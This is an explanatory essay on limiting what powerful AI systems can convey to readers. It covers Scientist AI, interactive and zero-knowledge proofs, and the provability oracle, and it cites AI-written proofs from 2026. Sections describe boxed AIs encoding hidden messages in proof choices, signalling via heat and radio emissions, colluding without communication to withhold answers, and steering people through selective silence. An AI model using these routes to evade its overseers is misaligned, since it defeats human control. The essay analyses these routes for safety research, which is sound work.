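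Cohen's original idea came closer to rewarding an explanation for informing its reader. The operator would read BoMAI's answer and then predict the answer to a randomly drawn question, such as whether a certain compound suppresses a certain protein. Someone would later check the prediction outside the room, and its accuracy would set the reward. Cohen noted that with an obvious scoring rule, BoMAI could score well by always advising the operator to predict failure, since most things fail. He expected a better rule to fix this but did not claim much confidence in the approach.

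### Scientist AI

Cohen later joined the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other colleagues in proposing Scientist AI, a system that would have no goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part, the world model, generates theories that might explain the observed data, and another answers questions by estimating how probable an answer is, given those theories. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes the core of the system as a Predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability.

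Scientist AI's intended readers include scientists and other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues want it to summarize its reasons and let readers ask why each argument holds, much as scientists do in peer review. In another use, it would act as a guardrail on an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm. A program would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit chosen by people. No person would need to read an explanation, and the decision to allow or block would be a single bit.

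Bengio and colleagues think such a system can safely explain at length because its training gives it nothing to gain from the reader's reaction. They set the training objective independently of the system's interactions with the real world. LawZero calls the corresponding property consequence invariance: the training process prevents feedback about an answer's effects. LawZero also rewrites the training data to separate facts from statements about them. "A doctor wrote that the drug is safe" would then be a fact about what a doctor wrote, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. A system trained to imitate people might instead repeat the doctor's opinion, or agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

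As a further precaution, people can ask for predictions in an imagined world where Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect. This is close to the counterfactual oracle's 𝔼(F | E), but nobody has to hide real answers. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using another copy of the system to withhold predictions that would influence the world unethically, for example by swinging an election.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the safety argument in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They train the Predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement should have given the evidence. LawZero announced the paper in July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, as a formal safety case, but the paper describes its arguments as "semi-formal". One argument concerns the accuracy of the predictions and the other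 the safety of the outputs. Both depend on training making the Predictor an honest approximation of that posterior.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A system without goals might acquire some by accident. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio answers that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. But training does not pick predictors at random, so their small share does not show that training is unlikely to produce one. In 2019, a commenter on the counterfactual oracle noted that systems that look beyond the current question may be simpler or easier for training to find, even if nothing rewards them for it. In the discussion of BoMAI, another comment expressed doubt that training predictive models would make this problem much easier, and its writer was willing to bet against that claim at even odds, but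 not at 1:2. Neither side has measured how often goals appear.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the ability to act. It aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Writing long explanations for people gives a system an important way to act, so the case for allowing this depends mostly on keeping the system from having goals.

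An honest system can also leave things out, which matters a great deal for explanations. Bengio says that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie, and that this only partly solves the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose there are ten true considerations about a drug, five favourable and five unfavourable, and an explanation has room for three. The writer can choose them in 120 ways, which amounts to almost 7 bits of choice. A Predictor could rate every sentence as almost certainly true even if all three considerations were favourable.

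This question is a practical one for LawZero's design, which pairs a generator that produces ideas with a neutral estimator, the Predictor, that checks them. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, any agency needed for creative thought goes into separate code that people can audit and that the Predictor controls. If a reader were given a long explanation of why a drug is safe, checking each sentence would not catch a biased selection of facts, but the reader could ask the Predictor how likely the drug is to be safe overall. The answer would be only a number, which the reader would have to trust because of the system's training or track record.

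There are practical objections too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design differ significantly from how advanced models are usually trained. Scientist AI's long-term plan, for example, calls for training its parts from scratch. Podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, says critics worry that the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper, and that it could arrive too late because leading models advance quickly and are expensive to match.

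Wiblin also raises the objection that the world wants agents, and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio replies that newer research extends the design so that people can turn the same honest Predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. But an agent has a task, and may do better at it if people agree with its plans. Its explanations would then need the same scrutiny as any other agent's, unless the Predictor can catch a misleading selection of true statements as reliably as a false statement.

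## How many bits does it take to convince a checker that does not trust the sender?

LawZero and Cohen try to build a system that has no reason to mislead its readers. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists, who study how much work a problem takes, have instead modeled a powerful sender, the prover, that will send anything to get a false claim accepted, and a weaker checker, the verifier, that trusts nothing it receives. They count the bits each side sends, so their theorems quantify the conflict between a narrow channel and a checkable answer.

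### Why a useful certificate is long

The simplest case is a question in NP, where a certificate can quickly confirm a "yes". Suppose a mapmaker wants to colour 100 regions with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A prover that has found a colouring can send it in 100 × log₂ 3, or about 158 bits. The verifier compares each pair of neighbours and is then certain that the colouring is valid. A verifier that had to try every colouring would have up to 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, to check.

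Three-colouring is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

If a certificate had only 10 bits, the verifier could test all 1,024 possible certificates without the prover. In general, a b-bit certificate saves the verifier at most a factor of 2ᵇ in work. A certificate is therefore worth sending only if it has too many possible values for the verifier to try them all, and people cannot consider that many messages in advance either.

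### A proof in 20 bits

A verifier that asks questions can be convinced with far fewer bits. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives an example using graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. The relabelling itself is a certificate that they are isomorphic, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Listing every relabelling to show that each one fails is impractical, because even 50 points have 50! relabellings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

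The prover can still convince the verifier that two graphs differ:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the graphs, then shuffles its labels at random.
2. It sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover replies with one bit, naming the graph that the shuffled copy came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the reply doesn't match the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover passes 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

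In Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's protocol, the verifier sends all the shuffled graphs at once, so the proof takes two messages. For graphs with 50 points, which have 1,225 possible lines, the verifier sends about 24,500 bits and the prover sends 20.

The prover's bits are convincing without an explanation because the verifier's coin tosses are secret. A wine taster who names the right bottle in 20 blind tastings shows that the wines differ without describing either one, but the same answers would show nothing if the taster could see the labels. Likewise, a prover that could read the verifier's memory or predict its coin tosses could pass every round even if its claim were false. A verifier that tosses no coins can confirm only claims in NP, because the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as a certificate.

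These 20 bits give the prover almost no influence over the verifier. The verifier accepts only one string of replies, which it already knows, so the prover can only choose whether to pass or fail. But the verifier learns nothing about how the graphs differ.

### Limits on provers that send few bits

Twenty well-chosen bits probably cannot show that a map has a three-colouring. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, showed why by treating all possible conversations between prover and verifier as a tree. They average over the verifier's coin tosses where the verifier speaks, and take the prover's best reply where the prover speaks. The number at the root is then the best chance that any prover has of being believed. By their definition of a proof, this chance is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one. If the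 conversation is short, the tree is small enough for the verifier to estimate that number, and so judge the claim, without any prover.

*On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* (Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2002) strengthened the results for provers that send few bits. In the table, n is the length of the question, poly(n) is some fixed power of n, and O(c) means at most a constant times c.

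| Limit on the conversation | Consequence | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| c bits in both directions together | A program that tosses coins can answer the question alone in time 2^O(c) · poly(n) | Goldreich and Håstad |
| c bits from the prover, who sees the verifier's coins | A program can do so in time 2^O(c log c) · poly(n) | Goldreich and Håstad |
| c bits from the prover, with secret coins | The same time is enough if the program also gets instant answers to NP questions | Goldreich and Håstad |
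| b bits from the prover, and the verifier always accepts true claims | "No" answers have certificates that take time 2ᵇ · poly(n) to check | Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson |
| b bits from the prover, in m messages | "No" answers have an interactive proof with O(m) messages, of complexity 2ᵇ · poly(mᵐ, n) | Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson |

Goldreich and Håstad's result for secret coins puts no limit on three-colouring, because a program with instant answers to NP questions can solve it anyway. The later results do limit it. If a prover could always convince a verifier that a colourable map is colourable, using a number of bits proportional to log n, then every map that cannot be coloured would have a short certificate of that fact, and so would every "no" answer to a question in NP. NP would then be the same class as coNP, the questions whose "no" answers have short certificates, which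 most theorists doubt.

If the verifier may sometimes reject a true claim, the consequence is a little less drastic. With a fixed number of messages, a prover that needed only about log n bits would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, to its second level. Most theorists doubt that too. Goldreich (2003) summarizes the work as evidence that provers cannot convince anyone of NP-complete claims with significantly fewer bits than an ordinary certificate uses. The evidence is strong but depends on unproved conjectures.

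These theorems also concern how the number of bits grows, not its size for any one question. For n = 1,000,000, log₂ n is about 20. The theorems do not rule out a 20-bit proof about a particular map, but they make it very unlikely that one method could work for all maps with proofs that grow as slowly as log₂ n.

Another lower limit holds without any unproved assumption. A verifier could play both parts by choosing the prover's k bits at random, and it would guess the best replies at least once in about 2ᵏ tries. If a false claim's chance of passing were well below 2⁻ᵏ, the verifier could play the game many times, count how often it accepted, and tell true claims from false ones without a prover. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson point out that when k grows no faster than log n, such proofs cover only problems the verifier could already solve by itself. So unless the verifier could solve the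 problem alone, the prover must send about 20 bits to reduce the chance of error to one in a million, which is the number the graph proof uses.

Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson also worked out what a prover can do with a single bit. Let c be the chance that the verifier accepts a true claim and s the highest chance that it accepts a false one. For constants with 1 > c² > s > c/2, the problems with one-bit proofs are exactly those in the class SZK (statistical zero knowledge). Every problem in SZK can be reduced to deciding whether two programs that generate random samples have nearly the same output distribution or very different ones. The graph problem has this form because each program can randomly shuffle one of the graphs. If an NP-complete problem belonged to SZK, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, so almost nobody expects one bit to be enough for three-colouring.

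### What long conversations can prove

If the prover and verifier may exchange more messages, up to a fixed power of n, the prover can prove far more than NP contains. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff, Nisan and Shamir showed around 1990 that interactive proofs (IP) cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in many board games, on boards of any size, is in PSPACE. The theory of debate between AI systems also uses PSPACE.

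To illustrate the main idea, suppose the prover claims that the formula "x or y" is true for three of the four combinations of x and y. The verifier rewrites the formula as x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false.

1. The prover adds this up over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim.
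2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since x + 1 is then 6, the prover has to show that 5 + y − 5y adds up to 6.
3. The prover sends 5 − 4y. The verifier gets 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's expression gives 5 − 28 = −23, and so does the original one, 5 + 7 − 35.

A prover that claimed four combinations would need an expression whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. At x = 5 this gives 11, but the true value is 6, so the prover must now defend another false number. The lines 2x + 1 and x + 1 meet only at x = 0, so the prover avoids this only if the verifier picks 0. Real versions use remainders after division by a large prime, which gives the verifier a great many values to choose from.

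If the formula has 100 variables, each appearing at most ten times, and the prime is 101 bits long, the prover sends at most 1,100 coefficients to prove a count over 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. That is about 111,000 bits, or eight pages of text. A false count passes less than once in 10²⁷ tries. The method also proves claims that have no known short certificate. For example, if the formula describes the colourings of a map, proving that the count is zero proves that the map cannot be coloured.

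In the general protocol, the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem and the prover needs exponential time, as Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) point out in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*. They found proofs with a fixed number of rounds, but for a narrower class of computations.

Interactive proofs seem to need many rounds to reach the full power of IP. Theorists think proofs with a fixed number of rounds can prove little more than NP certificates can. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson showed that proofs with m messages can prove claims that proofs with far fewer messages cannot, assuming that counting the combinations that make a formula true is as hard as theorists believe.

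### Reading a few bits of a long proof

With a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions in the prover's long proof.

Spot-checking is unreliable for an ordinary proof. If one line in a thousand is wrong, a reader who samples ten lines has a 1% chance of finding it. But theorists showed in the early 1990s that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate in a longer, redundant form, in which any attempt to prove a false claim fails a large share of the possible spot checks. If at least half of the checks fail, the chance that 20 random checks all miss the false claim is at most about one in a million, however long the proof is. The verifier reads a fixed number of bits for each check.

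This does not contradict the limits on provers that send few bits, because the prover has to write out the whole proof before it knows which positions the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could invent a suitable answer for each one. The channel must therefore still carry the whole proof, although the verifier reads only a small part of it, chosen by coin tosses.

In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way to avoid sending the long proof. The prover keeps the proof and hashes each block of it, using a function that turns any amount of data into a short string. It then hashes the results in pairs until one string is left, and sends that string. The verifier picks a few positions, and the prover sends those blocks with the hashes that connect each one to the final string. If the proof has 2³⁰ blocks and each hash has 256 bits, each position takes 30 hashes, or 7,680 bits. Sixty positions take about 58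 kilobytes, plus the blocks.

Cryptographers call the result a succinct argument. Arguments that use hashes in this way typically take tens to hundreds of kilobytes today. Jens Groth's 2016 design, which some blockchains use, produces proofs of 192 bytes on one common choice of elliptic curve, however long the computation is. However, someone first has to generate its public settings from secret numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs.

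An argument convinces only someone who believes that the prover's computing power is limited. Kilian assumed that the prover cannot find a collision, two different inputs with the same hash. A prover that could find collisions could swap a block after learning which position the verifier had chosen. Goldreich and Håstad showed that, without such an assumption, proofs as short as Kilian's and with as few coin tosses exist only for problems that a computer can solve in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time is longer than polynomial time but far shorter than exponential time, and few theorists think every NP problem can be solved that quickly.

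This assumption is a weakness when the AI system may be more capable than the people checking it, because confidence in hash functions comes largely from people's failure to break them over many years. The graph proof doesn't depend on this assumption, because even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess.

### Proofs that convey nothing but the claim

A proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. This is because the verifier could have generated a similar conversation by itself. Suppose the prover knows a relabelling that turns one graph into another and wants to prove that one exists without revealing it. The prover sends a shuffled copy of one of the graphs. The verifier picks one of the two originals by tossing a coin, and the prover shows how to relabel that original to get the copy. If the graphs were not isomorphic,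 no copy could match both, so a cheating prover would fail at least half the time. An honest verifier sees only random shuffles of a graph it already had. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists.

Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets from the verifier, but it doesn't prevent the prover from steering the verifier. It assumes that the prover shuffles at random, as the protocol prescribes, but a prover with a message to send could choose shuffles that encode it. For graphs with 50 points, there are 50! possible relabellings, which gives the prover up to 214 bits of choice in each round. Over 20 rounds that comes to almost 4,300 bits, or about 900 characters, and the proof still passes.

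*Fair-Zero Knowledge*, by Lepinski, Micali and shelat, describes an auctioneer who sells a series of prints, keeps the bids secret, and proves in zero knowledge who won each sale. A crooked auctioneer could leak the winning bid to a friend by generating proofs until the first 20 bits of one match the first 20 bits of the bid. This would take about a million attempts, which is little work for a computer, and no one else would notice anything odd.

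The remedy is to leave the prover only one proof that the verifier will accept. The prover makes its random choices in a setup phase, before it knows what it will have to prove. From then on, each certificate it holds corresponds to exactly one acceptable proof. The verifier has to be able to check that the prover has stopped making random choices, so a promise to stop would not be enough.

The scheme relies on an unproved assumption about a problem in number theory, and each verifier has to give the prover one private message in a sealed envelope during setup. It also works only if the prover can find just one certificate. Three-colouring does not meet this condition because swapping the three colours around turns any colouring into five others, so the prover has at least six certificates to choose from, or 2.58 bits of choice.

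A rule could require the first valid colouring in alphabetical order, which is unique. But the verifier then needs proof that no earlier colouring works, and there is no known short certificate for that. An interactive proof can supply it, but the conversation is much longer. Some interactive proofs also leave the prover no choice about what to send. In the counting proof, a prover that sends anything but the correct expression almost always ends up defending a false number, even if its original claim was true.

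Theorists call a proof unambiguous if the prover has only one strategy that works. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) describes unambiguous proofs that handle many claims at once as a building block of the fixed-round proofs that Reingold and colleagues found. Oracle designs that use interactive proofs also depend on the proofs being unambiguous. A long proof need not give its sender any freedom to influence the reader, provided that a program checks every message against the rules.

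### When the checker is a person

All of these results need a formal claim, such as that a graph or a formula has a certain property. "This drug is safe" is not a formal claim until someone has written down what counts as safe, for whom and at what dose. An interactive proof would then settle the written version, but it would not close the specification gap between that version and what people mean by "safe".

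They also need a verifier that follows its instructions whatever it receives. A proof's error limit covers every message that any prover could send. Nobody can show the same for a person, who may get tired, skip a step or let a message change their mind about the rules. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study neural network verifiers that have to learn how to question a prover. Training doesn't guarantee an error limit either, so researchers would have to measure how often the verifier is fooled, and a stronger prover might fool it more often.

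Repeating a check reduces error more for a program than for a person. Twenty rounds of the graph proof bring the error down to about one in a million because the verifier tosses a new coin each time. If a misleading argument about a drug convinces 30% of doctors, about 30% will probably still be convinced after reading it 20 times, because whatever misled them the first time is still in the argument.

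Some of these proofs also convince only the verifier who took part. A colouring convinces anyone who checks it, so a mapmaker can pass it on to a colleague. A record of the graph proof contains only shuffled graphs and matching bits, which anyone who knew the coin tosses could have made up. A committee shown the record would have to trust whoever ran the verifier, or run the verifier with its own coin tosses.

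## Can a program read the proof and let only the verdict out?

People are unreliable checkers, so a designer can put a program between a powerful AI system and the people who want its answers. The program reads a proof of any length and reports only a one-bit verdict. Nobody sees the proof, which might be full of threats or flattery.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky and others developed this idea as the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a short list of axioms that is strong enough for most of mathematics. The oracle works in four steps:

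1. People choose a theorem and write it in a formal language.
2. The AI system looks for a proof from the ZF axioms and sends whatever it finds to a verifier program.
3. The verifier outputs 1 if every step of the proof follows the rules, and 0 otherwise.
4. People destroy the verifier with thermite, so that nothing else can leave it.

People fix the theorem in advance, so the system cannot influence what a 1 means. If the verifier works properly, the system cannot get a 1 for a claim that has no proof. It can only choose whether to hand over a proof it has found.

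The verifier must have no flaws, because the system might send it a file built to exploit one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem doesn't rule out a safe checker, although a commenter on Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* thought it did. The theorem shows that any sufficiently rich formal system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. This is an obstacle to finding proofs, but a checker receives a finished proof and only has to compare each line with the rules. Christiano pointed out that Gödel's own argument assumes a program that does this correctly. Ordinary programming errors are a more realistic worry. Another commenter estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines, and argued that a proof checker needs far fewer lines than that.

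The computer running the AI system also gives off heat and radio waves, which the system might use to send signals. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggested running the system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program while the program and its results stay encrypted. People would decrypt only the bit that records whether the output passed the check. Anything else the machine gave off would look like noise to anyone without the key. This guarantee depends on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard to compute, and Christiano noted that the known encryption schemes were very inefficient.

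### Recovering a proof from yes-or-no answers

A verdict confirms that a proof exists without providing it. Christiano showed how people could recover the whole proof from verdicts alone.

He assumed an AI system that cares above all about a reward that people control. The system sends its proof to a filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid and meets the conditions people have set. People reward the system if the filter reports success and punish it if not. They then ask a fresh copy a narrower question.

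Finding a factor of 143 shows how this works. The only factors, apart from 1 and 143 itself, are 11 and 13, which are 1011 and 1101 in binary. A system that sent its answer directly could choose either, so it would have one bit of remaining choice. Under Christiano's scheme, people would ask eight systems instead:

| System | Can you find a factor that... | Filter's report | What people conclude |
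|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | has 1 binary digit? | No | |
| 2 | has 2 digits? | No | |
| 3 | has 3 digits? | No | |
| 4 | has 4 digits? | Yes | The shortest factor has 4 digits |
| 5 | has 4 digits and starts with 0? | No | It starts with 1 |
| 6 | has 4 digits and starts with 10? | Yes | It starts with 10 |
| 7 | has 4 digits and starts with 100? | No | It starts with 101 |
| 8 | has 4 digits and starts with 1010? | No | It is 1011, or 11 |

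If every system does its best, the result is the shortest valid answer, with ties broken alphabetically, so no system can choose 13 over 11 when both are valid.

The method needs about two questions for each bit of the answer, so a proof of 10 million bits would take 20 million questions. Christiano also described a faster method, which would need only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits. People first find the length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, which takes about 40 questions because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. They then add random conditions that each rule out about half of the valid proofs. If 1,024 proofs are valid, ten such conditions leave one on average. A proof of a trillion bits might need up to a trillion conditions, so finding the right number takes another 40 or so questions. A system sends a whole proof through the filter only after these steps,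 when it can find only one that will pass.

Christiano acknowledged that the scheme protects people only from an answer chosen to harm them. If almost all cures for cancer also wiped out humanity, the first cure in alphabetical order probably would too.

### Why Christiano gave up the scheme

The filter never reports a proof that does not exist, but a system can withhold a real one. Suppose system 6 in the table withholds its proof. The filter reports "no", and people conclude that the factor starts with 11. System 7 then finds a factor starting with 110, and system 8 finds none starting with 1100, so people get 1101, which is 13. Because 13 divides 143, nobody notices that system 6 withheld a proof.

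System 6 is punished for staying silent. Christiano argued that no system would accept this punishment for the benefit of the others, because each cares most about its own reward. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the systems could cooperate without communicating, since each could work out that the others were in the same position and would reason the same way. Another commenter suggested they might aim for the first proof in alphabetical order that contains a message harmful to humanity. Each system could identify that target by itself and stay silent whenever a question led elsewhere.

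About two years later, Wei Dai raised the further possibility that the systems might commit to cooperating before they look for a proof, when none of them knows whether it will gain or lose from the deal. The factoring example shows why this could appeal to them. If every system is honest, only systems 4 and 6 of the eight get the reward. If system 6 stays silent, only systems 4 and 7 get it. A system that chooses a policy before it learns its question has a 2 in 8 chance of a reward either way, so joining the conspiracy doesn't lower its expected reward. In other cases joining might lower it, but might still be worthwhile.

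Another commenter, cousin_it, had already warned that a system with broad beliefs about what worlds might exist could work out that other boxed AIs were likely to exist, and could conspire with them.

Some readers defended the scheme by arguing that if a system ranks its own reward above everything else, nothing the others offer can make up for losing it. But then the problem is how to build such a system. Christiano came to agree with the critics. He first added a note that nobody knew how to prove that a rational agent would behave as the scheme requires. For example, a system whose goal is for people to press a reward button might still refuse to cooperate in case it is in a simulation and the real button works differently. He later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it.

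The objection applies to reports of "no". A "yes" about a preset theorem is still reliable, because the filter has seen a valid proof.

### Making the system prove a "no"

A later proposal uses interactive proofs to deal with silence. In Christiano's scheme, a "no" means only that one system produced nothing. An interactive proof can also show that no answer with certain properties exists, so people could demand proof of a "no" as well. System 6 could not prove that 143 has no four-digit factor starting with 10, so its silence would count as a failure to answer, and people would not follow the wrong branch.

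The proposal asks for the shortest certificate, or the alphabetically first if several tie for shortest. Only one answer is correct, so the system has no choice about what to send. An interactive proof can verify that answer because the problem is in PSPACE, since a computer can go through the candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory.

The system then has to do much more than find a proof. When a reader suggested asking for a proof and a proof that no shorter one exists, Christiano answered that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted they could show their proof was the shortest. The interactive proposal would also require extra work. Its proposer did not know how much, and thought it might be too much for a careful team competing with less careful ones.

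A system that cannot lie can still steer people towards one plan by refusing to answer, as an oracle could by replying "undetermined". The proposer considered this a potentially fatal problem. Each question gives the system about one bit of influence, so a thousand questions give it 125 bytes. One reader asked whether a system could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", which would take about 8,000 questions. The proposer thought the problem could be worse than this if people responded to refusals by asking more questions or relaxing their safety conditions.

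One partial remedy is to give several systems problems of different difficulty and stop using any system that fails a problem that others solve. To avoid being caught, a dishonest system would have to predict which problems people and other systems will solve. Another partial remedy is to decide on the whole list of questions in advance, so that a system's silence on one question does not change what people ask next. But someone who can write that list already has most of a plan.

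### Is a safe verdict worth having?

Critics of the provability oracle accept that it might be safe but think it would be nearly useless, because the hard part of most problems is deciding what to prove. The argument draws on experience at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works on AI safety. Researchers there rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted, and when they did, they usually found out within a few days whether it was true. A provability oracle would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's research only perhaps a week or a month ahead.

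Letting the system suggest theorems would help more, but it would also reopen the channel. If the system proposed a design for a new AI, with proofs of the design's properties attached, it could influence what people build in many ways. The proofs would confirm only the stated properties.

Supporters reply that many useful tasks are already easy to specify. A program can check whether software meets a formal specification, whether a given input makes it crash, or whether a chip design computes the right function. The check can be any program people can run, even a slow one, and need not be a formal proof.

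Yudkowsky made a broader claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that if an output of a powerful AI system is enough to make the world safe from other dangerous AI systems, people cannot check it. He reasoned that a plan that could do this would have to use facts about the world that people do not know, so they could not work out its consequences.

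The interactive-proof proposal was a reply to that argument. If chemistry and physics follow mathematical laws, people might be able to write down what a molecular machine has to do, and a program could then check a design without anyone understanding it. The proposer did not know whether such a specification is possible and considered most of the easier applications, such as finding software flaws, too weak to secure the world. The reply also leaves much of Yudkowsky's point unanswered, because a specification covers only what people thought to write down, and he was worried about consequences they would not foresee.

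Within mathematics the objection is weaker, because a bare verdict can be worth a lot. Large parts of number theory assume a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says where certain functions related to the prime numbers equal zero. If it is true, all of those conditional results become theorems, and mathematicians need only one bit to know that. However, they usually expect more from a proof. One commenter under Christiano's post gave the example of Andrew Wiles, whose proof of Fermat's last theorem also made great progress on a deeper conjecture, which others finished proving a few years later. A bare verdict that Fermat's last theorem is true would not have helped them prove that conjecture.

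### AI-written proofs in 2026

Mathematicians can now test these arguments on real cases, because AI systems have started to produce proofs faster than people can read them. Many of these proofs come with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, none of which used "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. According to experts quoted by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean checks whether a theorem follows, so it could not show whether ideas were properly credited.

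On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, drawn from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, which left 719, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. For the rest, readers had only the written argument, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported OpenAI's warning that some of these could contain problems.

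Mathematicians could not quickly judge the unformalized results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University said in Superinteressante (2026) that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so hard to follow that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on how to release the work, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the panel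 had not endorsed the findings.

Sutherland also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model had failed to solve. He wanted this for open science, but the list would also help anyone worried about withheld answers, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the failures follow a pattern. At one bit each, verdicts on all 4,000 problems would fit in 500 bytes.

A case very close to the provability oracle arose on 20 November, on the problem its supporters had used as their example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he left one out because the machine-written draft ran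 to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that such claims appear every year and are almost always wrong, so mathematicians had good reason to doubt this one.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two organizations ran the proof through several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages. The Lean community took a day to accept the proof. Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The organizations also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. These precautions address the worry about a flawed verifier, and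 they let people rely on a proof that none of them had read.

People still want to understand a proof after they have the verdict. Alpöge intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in a Financial Times report summarized by 72news.ru (2026) that mathematicians need to know why a result holds as well as what is true. The same report quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who found that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work. He doubted that anyone understood the proof, and nobody had yet verified it. His experience suggests that a result can be useful without an explanation, but it also shows how easily people start to rely on a result before checking it.

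### The specification gap in practice

To close the specification gap, people have to compare the formal statement at the top of a Lean file with the question they meant to ask. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy, because the statement takes only a few lines once mathematicians have agreed on the definitions in Mathlib, the standard Lean library. Reviewers could skip nearly all of the 17 million lines, as long as they confirmed that the proof had no missing steps or extra assumptions.

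A claim that OpenAI made on 26 October shows how the comparison can go wrong. The company announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Physicists use the theory constantly, but nobody had shown that its equations describe a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Doing so is one part of a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a $1 million award. The other part is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has more than zero mass. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI at first kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. The physicists later released the Lean code.

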